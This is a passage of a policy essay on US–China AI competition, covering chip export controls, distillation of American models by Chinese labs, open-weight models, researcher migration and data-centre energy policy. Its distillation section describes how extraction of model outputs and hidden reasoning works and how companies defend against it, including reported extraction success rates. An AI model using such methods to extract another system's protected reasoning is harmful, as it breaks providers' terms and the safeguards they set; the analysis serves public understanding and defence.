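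The best evidence for selling chips to China is that Chinese AI companies are moving away from Nvidia. Chan believes the controls pushed them into working with Huawei and Cambricon, and may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term. DeepSeek is now moving its software from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's alternative, CANN. Huawei has also made its newest chips more compatible with CUDA, which makes it easier to leave Nvidia.

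But dependence works only if the customer is willing, and Beijing has been trying to escape it. Its plans for its own chip industry date from 2014, eight years before the broad controls, and it discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips even when Washington allowed them. Washington's reversals must have strengthened its resolve. A Chinese company that lost access to the H20 in April 2025 and regained it in July would be foolish to rely on Nvidia in the long term, whatever the next licence allowed. Selling chips consistently from the start might have kept China dependent, but that option is mostly gone.

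The argument that selling chips to China funds American research is weaker when chips are scarce. If Nvidia can sell every chip it can produce, a sale to China brings in little extra money and leaves an American customer waiting. The administration seems to have recognized this risk, since the January rule includes conditions on supply.

It is harder to tell which side DeepSeek's efficiency gains support. DeepSeek did much of the work on R1 with H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules and could legally sell to China until late 2023. R1 is often cited as proof that controls fail, but it is as much evidence of a gap in the rules as of a problem with controls in general. Scarcity gave DeepSeek a strong reason to economise, and its methods let it do more with the chips it had. The same methods would also have let it do more with ten times as many chips. American companies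 do have more chips and can use the methods DeepSeek publishes, so if everybody adopts them, models become cheaper but the gap in compute remains.

The reported delays support the opponents of sales, since a company that could do as well without Nvidia chips would not expect its release schedule to double when it lost them. Moonshot's staff also thought that compute available in China could not make up the shortfall. But Chan testified that smuggling and overseas rental were among the likely reasons Chinese developers stayed close, along with efficiency and distillation. If he is right, the controls have been weaker in practice than on paper, and their disappointing results don't show what strict controls would do.

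Many claims about the controls' effect go further than this. Chow (2026) recalled in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts put the American lead at three years or more when the controls began in 2022, and that it then shrank to months. This is a fair reason to doubt that controls can freeze the gap, but it doesn't show that they had no effect. The early figure was only a guess, and nobody can observe how fast Chinese developers would have moved with all the chips they wanted. The lag's apparent widening since October is no better evidence that controls work, because developers trained most of the models involved before the November rule existed, and part of the measured change came from new tests.

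The controls probably slowed Chinese developers, though nobody has measured by how much. They also gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia. Which effect matters more depends largely on timing. If the next two or three years decide the contest, as people who expect recursive self-improvement believe, a Chinese chip shortage now matters much more than a faster Chinese chip industry in the 2030s. If AI spreads slowly, as electricity did, the faster growth of China's chip industry counts for more, though by Wang's estimate the United States would still have a decade's advantage in chips.

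Restrictions on chipmaking machines are easier to defend than restrictions on chips, whichever view of timing is right. They limit how many chips China can make, which helps people who want to deny it compute. They also help people who want China to keep buying from Nvidia, because it has more reason to buy American chips if it cannot make good ones. An administration that allowed sales of both H200s and lithography equipment to China would get neither benefit.

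## Copying, open models and talent

An American advance can also reach Chinese developers, sometimes very quickly, through distillation or through people who have worked at American companies. In February 2026 Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that it had caught the Chinese company MiniMax collecting Claude's answers to train an unreleased model. Anthropic released a new model of its own while this was happening, and it reported that MiniMax switched nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

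Chinese models trail American ones by six to nine months. If copying can start a day after a release, collecting the American model's answers takes up little of that time. Chinese developers must need most of it to turn those answers into a finished model and to work out what the answers can't teach them.

### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model in distillation the "teacher" and the model that trains on its answers the "student". Distillation originally meant only training the student to match the probability the teacher gives each possible next word. If p(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w and q(w) is the student's, training lowers the sum of −p(w) log q(w) over all words, which is smallest when q(w) equals p(w) for every word.

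A rival company usually sees only the words the teacher chose, but it can still train the student to make those words more likely by lowering −log q(w) for each one. The preferred term for this in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is training on synthetic data, meaning text written by another model.

The method saves the most effort on hard problems. Suppose a student can solve a certain kind of problem only once in 1,000 attempts. If the teacher solves it half the time, the student can get a correct solution from the teacher in about two requests instead of 1,000 attempts of its own. After studying enough of these solutions, the student might succeed once in ten attempts, which makes learning from its own work practical. The teacher's written reasoning is more useful than its final answer because the student can learn the steps, so American companies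 now hide much of their models' reasoning.

The leading developer gains much less from distillation because it has no stronger model to learn from. It can distil its best model into a cheaper one, but it has to discover new abilities by itself. A follower can skip part of that work, which now takes a lot of compute. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, the training done after a model has learned from a huge body of text, took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026.

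Saving compute matters most to companies that have little of it. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But a model that improved only by copying a stronger one would gain little more from copying once it had caught up.

### What American companies and agencies allege

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected output from OpenAI's models, according to the law and policy site Just Security. The same month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's responses through about 16 million exchanges. It later accused Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, according to eWeek.

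The White House took up the complaint in April. In a memo covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*.

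On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu) had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of this, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. CyberScoop quoted them as calling distillation campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy.

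In July, China's Commerce Ministry said publicly that the accusations had no basis in fact or law, and that American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. In private talks with American officials in Chengdu the same month, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, though they promised nothing specific. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, described the talks and noted that distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to train competing ones.

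### How much distillation explains

Anthropic and OpenAI are in the best position to count the requests that reach their servers. But outsiders can't check the counts, and neither company can see how much the answers improved a rival's model. Both companies also compete with the firms they accuse. The agencies' "billions of tokens" would be a tiny share of the trillions a developer uses to train a large model, so if the copied text mattered, it was because of its quality.

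Reuters offers more independent evidence, from more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University said they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba researchers said they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese.

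These papers show that distillation is ordinary practice in China, and that a team may consider even a few thousand good answers worth collecting. By that standard, 16 million exchanges could be a very large supply. But the published projects mostly used older American models to train smaller Chinese ones, and they don't show that any company's best model depended on distillation. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

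The evidence for state involvement is weaker still. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for factories, but do not tell companies to distil American models. One person familiar with the discussions said that developers had recently asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. This suggests that they were not carrying out instructions.

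A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, listing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher's essay, argues that data from frontier models is excellent for getting a model's reasoning started but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. On this view, a developer whose model already reasons well would lose fairly little if it could no longer copy. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* objected that people had turned an accusation against three companies into one against a whole country. The complaint was fair in the spring, but by September the agencies had named six companies, including several of China's best.

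Chinese developers can also follow American companies without using their models. A company that knows a method works can avoid much failed research. It can also buy training material similar to what American companies used. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* attributes part of the Chinese lag to the predictable time it takes to wait for exclusive deals to end, buy the material and train on it, so the lag need not mean that Chinese researchers are worse.

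ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six or seven, if it could not follow so closely. All the ways of following together therefore save China about seven months, which is a rough ceiling for distillation. Distillation alone probably saves a few months, equal to a large part of the measured lead but not enough to make it "the core" of Chinese progress.

### After the defences improved

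In October 2026 Chinese developers began to lose some of this help. Anthropic announced new protections for Claude's reasoning on 12 October. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said early evidence suggested that distillers were now getting 90 to 99% less data. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* added that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts and accused Z.ai of trying to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3.

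OpenAI published results from its own tests on 20 November. Testers extracted hidden reasoning from earlier requests in 54% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its old protections, and in 0.2% of attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra. For the request in progress, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

Both companies were assessing their own work, but there is some evidence from China. A researcher at a large Chinese technology company told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that a team might now need ten tries to collect the useful data that one try used to yield, and would then have to filter and clean it. That roughly matches a 90% reduction. Somebody in the AI data business told 36Kr that the new defences might hurt Chinese developers more than the chip limits do. The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, which summarised the article, noted that the original had since disappeared from the web. The evidence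 is limited to two anonymous people, who may have been speaking only for their own teams.

The defences also pushed distillation towards other companies' models. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported, from unnamed people, that many Chinese developers had turned to Google's latest models. A developer needs only one good model to copy, so American companies as a group are about as well protected as the least protected of them. The three agencies had urged them to share intelligence and to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. If a company suspected an honest customer by mistake, that customer would get worse answers without knowing it. Anthropic says its system wrongly flags people less than 0.1% of the time, which would still be many cases for a service with millions of users.

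Nobody can yet say how much the new defences have lengthened China's lag. They were introduced within about six weeks of the rule on rented chips, so either could have caused a delay at a company like Moonshot. A company that rents few chips abroad would be a clearer test. DeepSeek, which is moving to Huawei's chips, might be one, and Tom's Hardware has reported that it too is struggling with hidden reasoning.

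### Models that anyone can download

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models. Epoch AI calculated that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capabilities index, a gap of 8 points. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the gap roughly measures how far China lags, though it leaves out closed Chinese models.

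The four-month estimate may also understate how far open models lag. The same 8 points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months later. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, the highest-scoring open model in Epoch's data, scored 151.6 points when it came out in April. That was above GPT-5 (150.0), which was eight months old, but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months old. The uncertainty range for Kimi's score, 148.4 to 159.3, includes both of those scores.

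Chinese companies have several reasons to publish their weights:

- **Reach.** A foreign customer who distrusts a Chinese service can run the model on its own machines.
- **Compute.** A company short of chips cannot serve the whole world itself, and when others download its model, they supply the chips.
- **Politics.** In July 2026 Xi Jinping committed directly to openness and open source as a strategy, as Nathan Lambert noted on his podcast, Interconnects.

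These reasons could weaken, and there are a few signs that they have, but there is little evidence of a general move towards closed models. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026, as available only through an online service. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, so it has more to gain than Moonshot or Zhipu from charging for access. But Alibaba is one company, and Epoch lists no restrictions on the use of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, although Moonshot had restricted the use of Kimi K2 Thinking five months earlier.

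A lead over a rival that publishes its models is safer in one important way. If DeepSeek or Moonshot built the world's best model and published its weights, American companies could download it the same day, study it and train it further. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes a Western laboratory that lawfully learned from a Kimi model when building its own, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms would not have allowed with GPT or Claude. Sequoia invests in AI companies, but the legal point is sound. Published weights also let CAISI test Chinese models on its own computers, so American officials have a fairly good idea of what those models can do.

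A rival that kept its best models secret could overtake the United States without anyone outside noticing for months. The fear behind Amodei's limit on pacing is therefore more serious for a closed rival than for an open one. Even with an open rival, an American company that downloaded the weights would get a finished model without the data and experience that produced it, so it would still have to learn how to build the next one. A rival that has published every model so far could also withhold the next one, and would have the strongest reason to do so just when it had pulled ahead.

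An open-weight model with dangerous abilities is a safety risk because criminals everywhere can use it and its maker can't take it back. When an American company builds a model that is unusually good at hacking, the lag before anyone can download a similar one is also roughly the time defenders have to repair their software. AISI estimates the lag for hacking at four to seven months, which is short for a hospital or a water company. If American companies advanced more slowly, defenders would probably have more time, since Chinese developers learn from them.

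### Dozens of developers

China's strength in AI is spread across many companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts the American frontier, largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with the dozens of Chinese companies that build competitive models. One of these, Z.ai, grew out of a university. A year after releasing its first MiMo models, the phone maker Xiaomi accounted for nearly a fifth of the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models. In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it had trained entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of the month it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter.

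Use on OpenRouter shows how quickly a newcomer can produce something people want, but it doesn't show that Meituan has caught up with Anthropic, because use reflects price as well as ability. Lambert wrote in November 2025 (reposted in Willison, 2025) that many Chinese companies had come close to the best open models in only about six months, and that some had started only after DeepSeek's success.

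Gul concludes that China would remain near the frontier even if one or two of its companies failed badly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July to sanction companies that distil American models, but sanctions on the six that the agencies named would leave ByteDance, Tencent, Xiaomi, Meituan and others still developing models. Slowing all the Chinese developers requires measures that apply to the whole country, such as limits on chipmaking equipment.

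Having so many developers also spreads China's compute thin. The country has far less compute than the United States, and if dozens of companies divide it, few of them can do a very large training run. A commenter on the 36Kr article, quoted by unwire.hk, thought China would do better with fewer developers, because the current ones repeat one another's experiments and undercut one another's prices. Publishing weights and methods reduces the duplicated work, since each company can start from the best work of the others. The large number of Chinese developers and their openness therefore support each other, and if the strongest companies stopped publishing, the weaker ones would suffer first.

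### Where the researchers work

Researchers know things that neither weights nor papers contain, such as which experiments failed. Chinese companies have recruited some prominent researchers from the United States, including Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. Qian argues that such examples are misleading, and most of the numbers support her. Some of the numbers count people at one date (a stock) and others count people moving (a flow), and the two kinds can lead to opposite conclusions.

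| Figure | What it measures | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 35.7% | China's share of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025 | Stock |
| 87 of 100 | Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019 who were still at one in 2025 | Flow out (13 left) |
| 89% fall since 2017 | AI researchers moving to the United States | Flow in |
| One-twentieth | DeepSeek's staff compared with Anthropic's at the end of 2025 | Stock |
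| About one-eighth | Pay at Chinese laboratories compared with American ones | Neither, but it affects both flows |

Qian gives all of these figures except the 89% fall, which is from Stanford HAI's 2026 report. If the gaps in staff and pay both apply to DeepSeek, its wage bill is about 1/160 of Anthropic's. The chip shortage makes it even harder for Chinese companies to attract researchers.

That 87 researchers stayed is reassuring about people who were already established in the United States in 2019. Losing 13 in six years works out to about 2.3% a year, and some of the 13 may have gone to countries other than China. But the figure doesn't cover a student who finished a doctorate in Beijing in 2025 and never applied for an American job. The Stanford figure covers people like that, and it isn't limited to Chinese researchers.

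The number of foreign AI researchers in the United States can stay near its old level for years after arrivals have nearly stopped. Suppose, as an invented example, that the country has 10,000 of them, loses 2.3% a year and gains 1,000 a year. If arrivals fall by 89%, to 110 a year, the total will drop to about 9,800 after two years. With the old arrivals, it would have grown to about 11,500.

Qian thinks any loss of talent would be too slow to matter during any safety slowdown by American companies. This is probably right, since most new arrivals are junior and need time to become productive. But if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, the relevant period is a decade, and over that time an 89% fall in arrivals would be one of the more serious threats to the American lead.

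Immigration policy is part of the explanation, though the Stanford figure can't show how large a part, because better jobs elsewhere would also keep people away. In September 2025 Trump signed a proclamation that charged employers $100,000 for each new petition for an H-1B, the visa usually used to hire skilled workers from abroad. A leading AI company can afford that for somebody it badly wants, but a university or a start-up often can't. Admitting more researchers would be one of the few ways to lengthen the American lead without taking time away from safety work. Some might take secrets with them when they go home, but judging by the 2019 group, most would stay.

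## Electricity, climate policy and the race

China is short of advanced chips, but it can build power stations much faster than the United States. Doug Burgum, Trump's interior secretary, thinks America must therefore burn more coal and gas to run its data centres, and that climate change can wait. The administration has cut many pollution rules since 2025, partly for this reason. It has also delayed wind and solar projects that would have added electricity, so the race with China doesn't fully explain its energy policy.

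### Burgum's argument

Burgum held this view before he took office. At his Senate confirmation hearing in January 2025, he said the United States would lose its "AI arms race" with China unless it took full advantage of fossil fuels, according to *Doug Burgum's coal-filled energy plan for AI* (Nover, 2025). He wanted more "baseload" power, which comes from plants that can run day and night, such as coal plants.

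In April he told a conference in Washington that earlier governments had planned around the idea that "a degree of temperature change in 2100" was the world's biggest threat. The Washington Examiner's *Losing AI race to China is a bigger threat than global warming* reported that he thought the real threats were perhaps a nuclear weapon and losing the AI race. He blamed wind and solar power for the decline of industry in Britain and Germany, and said following them would be catastrophic for the United States. Climate Power's *Trump’s Plan to Sabotage America’s AI Race* quotes him saying by July that there were two existential threats, "and neither one of them is climate change". The first was an Iranian nuclear weapon.

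Burgum went furthest in September 2025 at Gastech, a gas industry conference in Italy. "What's going to save the planet is winning the AI arms race," he told reporters, adding that winning required power "right now". Schonhardt and Hiar (2025), in *Burgum*, reported that he worried about the next generation but considered rising temperatures "all solvable".

The argument depends on four claims: that losing the AI race would do permanent damage, that American companies will lose it without much more electricity in the next few years, that coal and gas can supply that electricity sooner or more reliably than anything else, and that people can deal with warming later.

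The first claim is the administration's usual one about a single decisive win, and it is no stronger here. The last is also weak. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so temperatures would stay high long after emissions stopped. Reversing the warming would mean removing carbon dioxide from the air on an enormous scale, or cooling the planet artificially. Burgum may believe that very powerful AI would provide a cheap way to do this, which would explain his remark about saving the planet, but then he is relying on a technology nobody has yet built. When Schonhardt and Hiar asked his department how the AI race threatened people's existence, a spokesperson did not explain, and replied that anyone who couldn't understand its importance "probably shouldn't be reporting on this issue".

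### What the administration did, and why

Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office. In April 2025 the Interior Department used it to shorten approvals for fossil fuel and mining projects, which typically take years, to 28 days at most. The faster process excluded wind and solar. Burgum insisted that the White House had shown no "hostility" towards renewable energy and was only worried about excessive subsidies.

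That spring the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempted 47 companies for two years from Clean Air Act limits on mercury and other toxic pollution from coal plants. Global News' *Trump’s EPA moves to scrap emission limits for U.S. power plants* reported that the agency wanted to stop plants from closing while data centres pushed up demand. In June 2025 the EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, proposed repealing Biden's carbon rules for power plants. He predicted that data centres would use 10% of American electricity within ten years, up from 3–4%, and said that more gas and coal would help "make America the AI capital of the world".

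In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger human health, the basis for regulating them (Mondaq, *Power Plants See Fewer Emissions Regulations As EPA Repeals Greenhouse Gas Limits*). On 14 September it repealed most of the power-plant rules, which would have required some coal plants and new gas plants to capture 90% of their carbon dioxide. EPA (2026) projected savings of $310 billion. Efficiency standards for new gas turbines remain, but the agency has proposed repealing those too. The trade group for investor-owned utilities supported the repeal of the carbon-capture standards (Lutz and Lawrence, 2026, *EPA scraps Biden power plant GHG rules, moves to eliminate other standards*). Environmental groups plan to sue.

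Meanwhile, the administration stopped work on offshore wind farms that were nearly complete, cancelled a $4.9 billion loan guarantee for a grid upgrade and took back a $20 billion fund for renewable energy in low-income areas.

| Measure | Date | How far AI explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions from mercury limits for coal plants | April 2025 | Largely, since they keep existing plants open as demand grows |
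| 28-day permits for fossil fuels and mining | April 2025 | Partly, but a policy meant only to add power would have included wind and solar |
| Repeal of the endangerment finding | February 2026 | Very little |
| Repeal of most power-plant carbon rules | September 2026 | Slightly; Republicans had fought such rules for a decade |
| Halting offshore wind farms | 2025 | Not at all, since it removes power |

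People link the repeal of the carbon rules to AI more often than any other measure. Blum (2026), in *Trump's ‘largest deregulatory action ever’ in the power sector*, reported that it would keep old coal plants open longer to power the AI boom. That may be its effect, but Trump would probably have repealed the rules anyway. His first administration replaced Obama's power-plant rules with weaker ones in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and he has called climate change a "con job", according to Michigan Public's *Trump's EPA repeals pollution limits on fossil fuel power plants* (2026). In his statement announcing the final repeal, Zeldin cited cheap, reliable electricity and a "war on coal" but did not mention AI. The legal case relied mostly on whether carbon capture was affordable and technically feasible, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules*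 (2026), and did not rely on AI.

The repeal also does little to meet the country's need for power "right now". The strictest standard for new gas turbines would have applied only from January 2032, and the limits on existing coal plants only from the 2030s. Investors consider the 2030s when they decide whether to build a plant or repair an old one, so the repeal probably has some effect today. The mercury exemptions fit Burgum's argument better, because existing coal plants can supply power next month.

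### What the companies promised and what they are building

Before the AI boom, Google and Meta set targets of net-zero emissions by 2030, Microsoft promised that by the same year it would remove more carbon than it emits, and Amazon set a net-zero target for 2040. By July 2024, Google's sustainability chief was calling the company's target "extremely ambitious".

The companies' sustainability reports from 2025 show why. Google reported 2024 emissions 51% above their 2019 level, and Microsoft reported emissions about 23% above 2020. Amazon's rose by about 6% in 2024, to roughly 68 million tonnes, though much of that total comes from its delivery business. These figures predate most of the companies' new gas plants.

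Many of those plants will never connect to the public grid. AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026) reported that the research firm Cleanview had counted about 60 planned American data centres with a combined 97 gigawatts of on-site generating capacity, about as much as all of Mexico's power stations. Only two gigawatts were running by August, mostly at Elon Musk's xAI, which had trucked gas turbines to its Memphis site in 2024. Amazon has a 7.5-gigawatt plant under way in Texas, and Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have similar projects. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed leases for more than 10 gigawatts.

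Companies that can't get ordinary power-station equipment are buying trailer-mounted generators, refurbished industrial turbines, and turbines designed for aircraft and warships. These are generally less efficient and more polluting. The NAACP, a civil rights group, has sued xAI, accusing it of running turbines illegally in Mississippi.

The companies would have a motive for this even without a Chinese rival, because a data centre earns nothing until it has power, and a grid connection can take years. They don't seem to share the administration's dislike of renewable energy. Climate Power, an environmental advocacy group, says that all four companies urged Republicans in 2025 to keep tax credits for renewables, but Republicans cut the credits. Google and Microsoft also signed deals for nuclear power.

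### How much carbon

A one-gigawatt data centre running at full load all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours of electricity. An efficient gas plant emits about 0.35 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so supplying the site would produce roughly 3 million tonnes a year. An inefficient turbine, at 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour, would emit about 4.4 million. Real sites don't run at full load all the time, and at two-thirds load the efficient plant would emit about 2 million.

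Estimates published in 2026 differ on how much gas plants for US data centres would emit. The Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, put the figure at 662 million tonnes a year, according to The Straits Times' *Gas plants for US data centres to fuel climate change*. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, found 181 gigawatts of planned gas plants beside data centres, including 165 gigawatts in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). Refresher's *Hrozba pro klima*, a Czech report on the same study, put the American plants' emissions at about 345 million tonnes a year.

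| Count | On-site capacity planned in the US | Emissions a year if companies build it all | Per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Integrity Project, July 2026 | 143 GW | 662 million tonnes | 4.6 million tonnes |
| Cleanview, August 2026 | 97 GW | Over 200 million tonnes | Over 2.1 million tonnes |
| BloombergNEF, November 2026 | 165 GW | 345 million tonnes | 2.1 million tonnes |

The highest estimate is what inefficient turbines would emit if they ran almost constantly. The other two are closer to what efficient plants would emit at two-thirds load, which seems more realistic, although companies are often buying inefficient equipment.

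The summary of BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) puts the increase at 10% of the American power sector's 2025 emissions. But an increase of 345 million tonnes would be about 23% of the roughly 1.5 billion tonnes the sector emitted. The 10% figure may leave out some emissions that the data centres would have caused anyway by using grid power. The analysts also worry that plants meant to be temporary will keep running once companies have paid for them.

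Forecasts for the whole power sector vary even more. *New US Data Centers Projected to Emit More Carbon* (Roston and Raimonde, 2026) reported that the Sierra Club, an environmental group, expected the sector's emissions to rise 42% between 2025 and 2030, mainly because of off-grid plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists projected a rise of 19 to 29%, and a journal article 28%. The research firm Rhodium Group projected that emissions in 2040 would be 24% below their 2025 level even in its worst scenario, because cheap renewables would keep replacing fossil fuels.

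The forecasts differ mainly on how many data centres companies will build and what will power them. A developer may announce several sites and build only one. In Rhodium Group's modelling, extra demand from data centres more than doubles new solar construction under baseline assumptions, but mostly leads to more gas power when conditions favour fossil fuels. The same data centre could therefore add a lot of carbon or fairly little, depending on decisions the administration is making now.

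None of these plans would warm the world by anything close to a degree. Climate scientists estimate that every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide raises the temperature by about 0.45°C. If the plants in BloombergNEF's count emitted 345 million tonnes a year for 30 years, they would emit about 10 billion tonnes in total and cause roughly 0.005°C of warming. Burgum was offering to accept far more harm than his policy would cause. But the small size of that contribution is a poor excuse for it, because almost all of the world's warming comes from contributions that look negligible one at a time.

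### Whether power or chips sets the limit

China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and the United States added 54, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. Capacity is the most a plant can produce, and a solar farm averages perhaps a fifth of that over a year. Both figures are therefore well above the new plants' average output, but the ten-to-one ratio is fairly accurate because most of the additions in both countries were solar and wind. In the United States, wind, solar and batteries made up more than 80% of new capacity in 2024, and the government expected about the same share for 2025.

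If the generating capacity China added in a single year runs at a fifth of its maximum on average, it will produce about 950 terawatt-hours a year. That is more than twice the 426 terawatt-hours that the International Energy Agency expects all American data centres to use in 2030.

China still can't turn most of that electricity into AI. Qian notes that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that the country has less power per person than the United States. The more important limit is chips. Even if each of the 750,000 AI chips that Huawei expected to make in 2026 drew two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, together they would need only 1.5 gigawatts. Cheap power lets Chinese companies run less efficient chips, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips.

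American companies have far more chips than Chinese ones but often can't get the electricity to run them. BloombergNEF found that slow grid connections were holding up projects. It has also nearly doubled its forecast for American data centres, which it expects to use about 20% of the country's electricity by 2035, up from 5.9% now, according to Latitude Media. Gas turbines are scarce as well. *US AI data centers could match Mexico's total CO2 output by 2030* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that turbine prices had risen 50% and that one manufacturer was taking reservations for delivery in 2032.

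Burgum is therefore right that electricity matters to the American lead, and it matters more to the United States than to China. But extra electricity would not increase compute proportionally, because American companies compete for scarce chips too.

### Whether blocking wind and solar slows data centres

If electricity is the American bottleneck, a government that wanted to win the AI race would allow every source of power. Jesse Jenkins, an energy modeller at Princeton, called the administration's obstruction of clean energy "the single biggest threat" to America's ability to shape the future of AI. John Ketchum, chief executive of the energy company NextEra, warned of shortages if the country took renewables "off the table". NextEra builds many wind and solar farms, but it also has a gas partnership with a turbine maker, and Ketchum still told investors that renewables were much faster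 to build, according to Latitude Media.

Climate Power says that solar and wind farms take one to two years to build and new fossil fuel plants take seven to ten. Seven to ten years is too high an estimate for the off-grid plants, some of which have won approval in weeks or months. Companies move this quickly by avoiding the grid and often by accepting worse turbines. Efficient conventional gas plants do face a long wait for equipment.

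Burgum replies that the sun doesn't always shine. This is a problem for data centres, which need power all night. To supply one gigawatt around the clock from solar alone, a company would need at least four gigawatts of panels, plus batteries and a great deal of land. BloombergNEF found that, for this reason, renewables had played an "extremely limited" role in on-site power. So companies choosing freely would still build a lot of gas power.

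But that argument is about powering a single site from a single source. A wind farm connected to the grid lets gas plants elsewhere burn less fuel on windy days, and with batteries it can help cover evening peaks. Neil Chatterjee, a Republican who used to chair the federal energy regulator, told the left that the country couldn't win without fossil fuels and the right that it couldn't win with fossil fuels alone.

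Climate Power counted nearly 14 gigawatts of planned generation that developers had cancelled or delayed by August 2025. Running at an average of 30% of capacity, those projects would have generated about as much electricity as four one-gigawatt data centres use. The administration did not cause every cancellation, and some of the projects were far from any data centre. Blocking wind and solar has probably slowed the expansion of American data centres somewhat and made their electricity more expensive, though nobody has measured by how much.

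### Whether restraint is pointless because China emits more

American cuts in carbon dioxide emissions help limit climate change whatever China does, because a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. The United States can't stop climate change alone. China emits more than twice as much, and people who defend the rollbacks often conclude from this that American cuts would achieve nothing. But the United States has emitted more in total than any other country, and the average American still emits about 50% more than the average Chinese person.

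A better version of the objection is that data centres would move to countries with dirtier power. Moving to China would be a serious problem, because China still gets more than half of its electricity from coal. But export controls keep the best American chips out of China, and American companies are unlikely to build their largest sites there. Trump's example was Google, and he complained that it wanted to build in Finland because of American permits. Finland gets nearly all its electricity from low-carbon sources, so that move would probably cut emissions.

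China is also trying to limit the carbon emissions of its own data centres. Under targets announced in July 2025, new data centres in its national computing hubs must get 80% of their electricity from clean sources, though this may be easier to meet on paper than in practice. Beijing is probably motivated as much by selling solar panels and importing less fuel as by the climate. Washington, by contrast, presents clean energy as an obstacle to AI.

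### The revolt against data centres

The strongest resistance to building data centres in the United States in 2026 came from voters. In June a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that one in three Americans approved of the fast pace of construction. In August 75% opposed having a data centre in their community, according to a Heatmap survey cited in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Maine's legislature passed a temporary halt on permits for large data centres in April, but the governor, a Democrat, vetoed it, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026). In Texas the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, paused new connections to the grid after years of courting the industry.

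Trump told communities that rejecting data centres would leave them "backwards and poor", and wrote on 31 August that "China could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement". *Led by Trump, GOP Extol Data Centers* (Brad Johnson, 2026), published on a climate news site, collects this and many similar statements. Dave McCormick, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, went further, saying that China was part of an "orchestrated campaign" to turn Americans against AI. According to a column in The Journal, an Irish news site, Speaker Mike Johnson called the revolt a Chinese psychological operation and said this was not a conspiracy theory.

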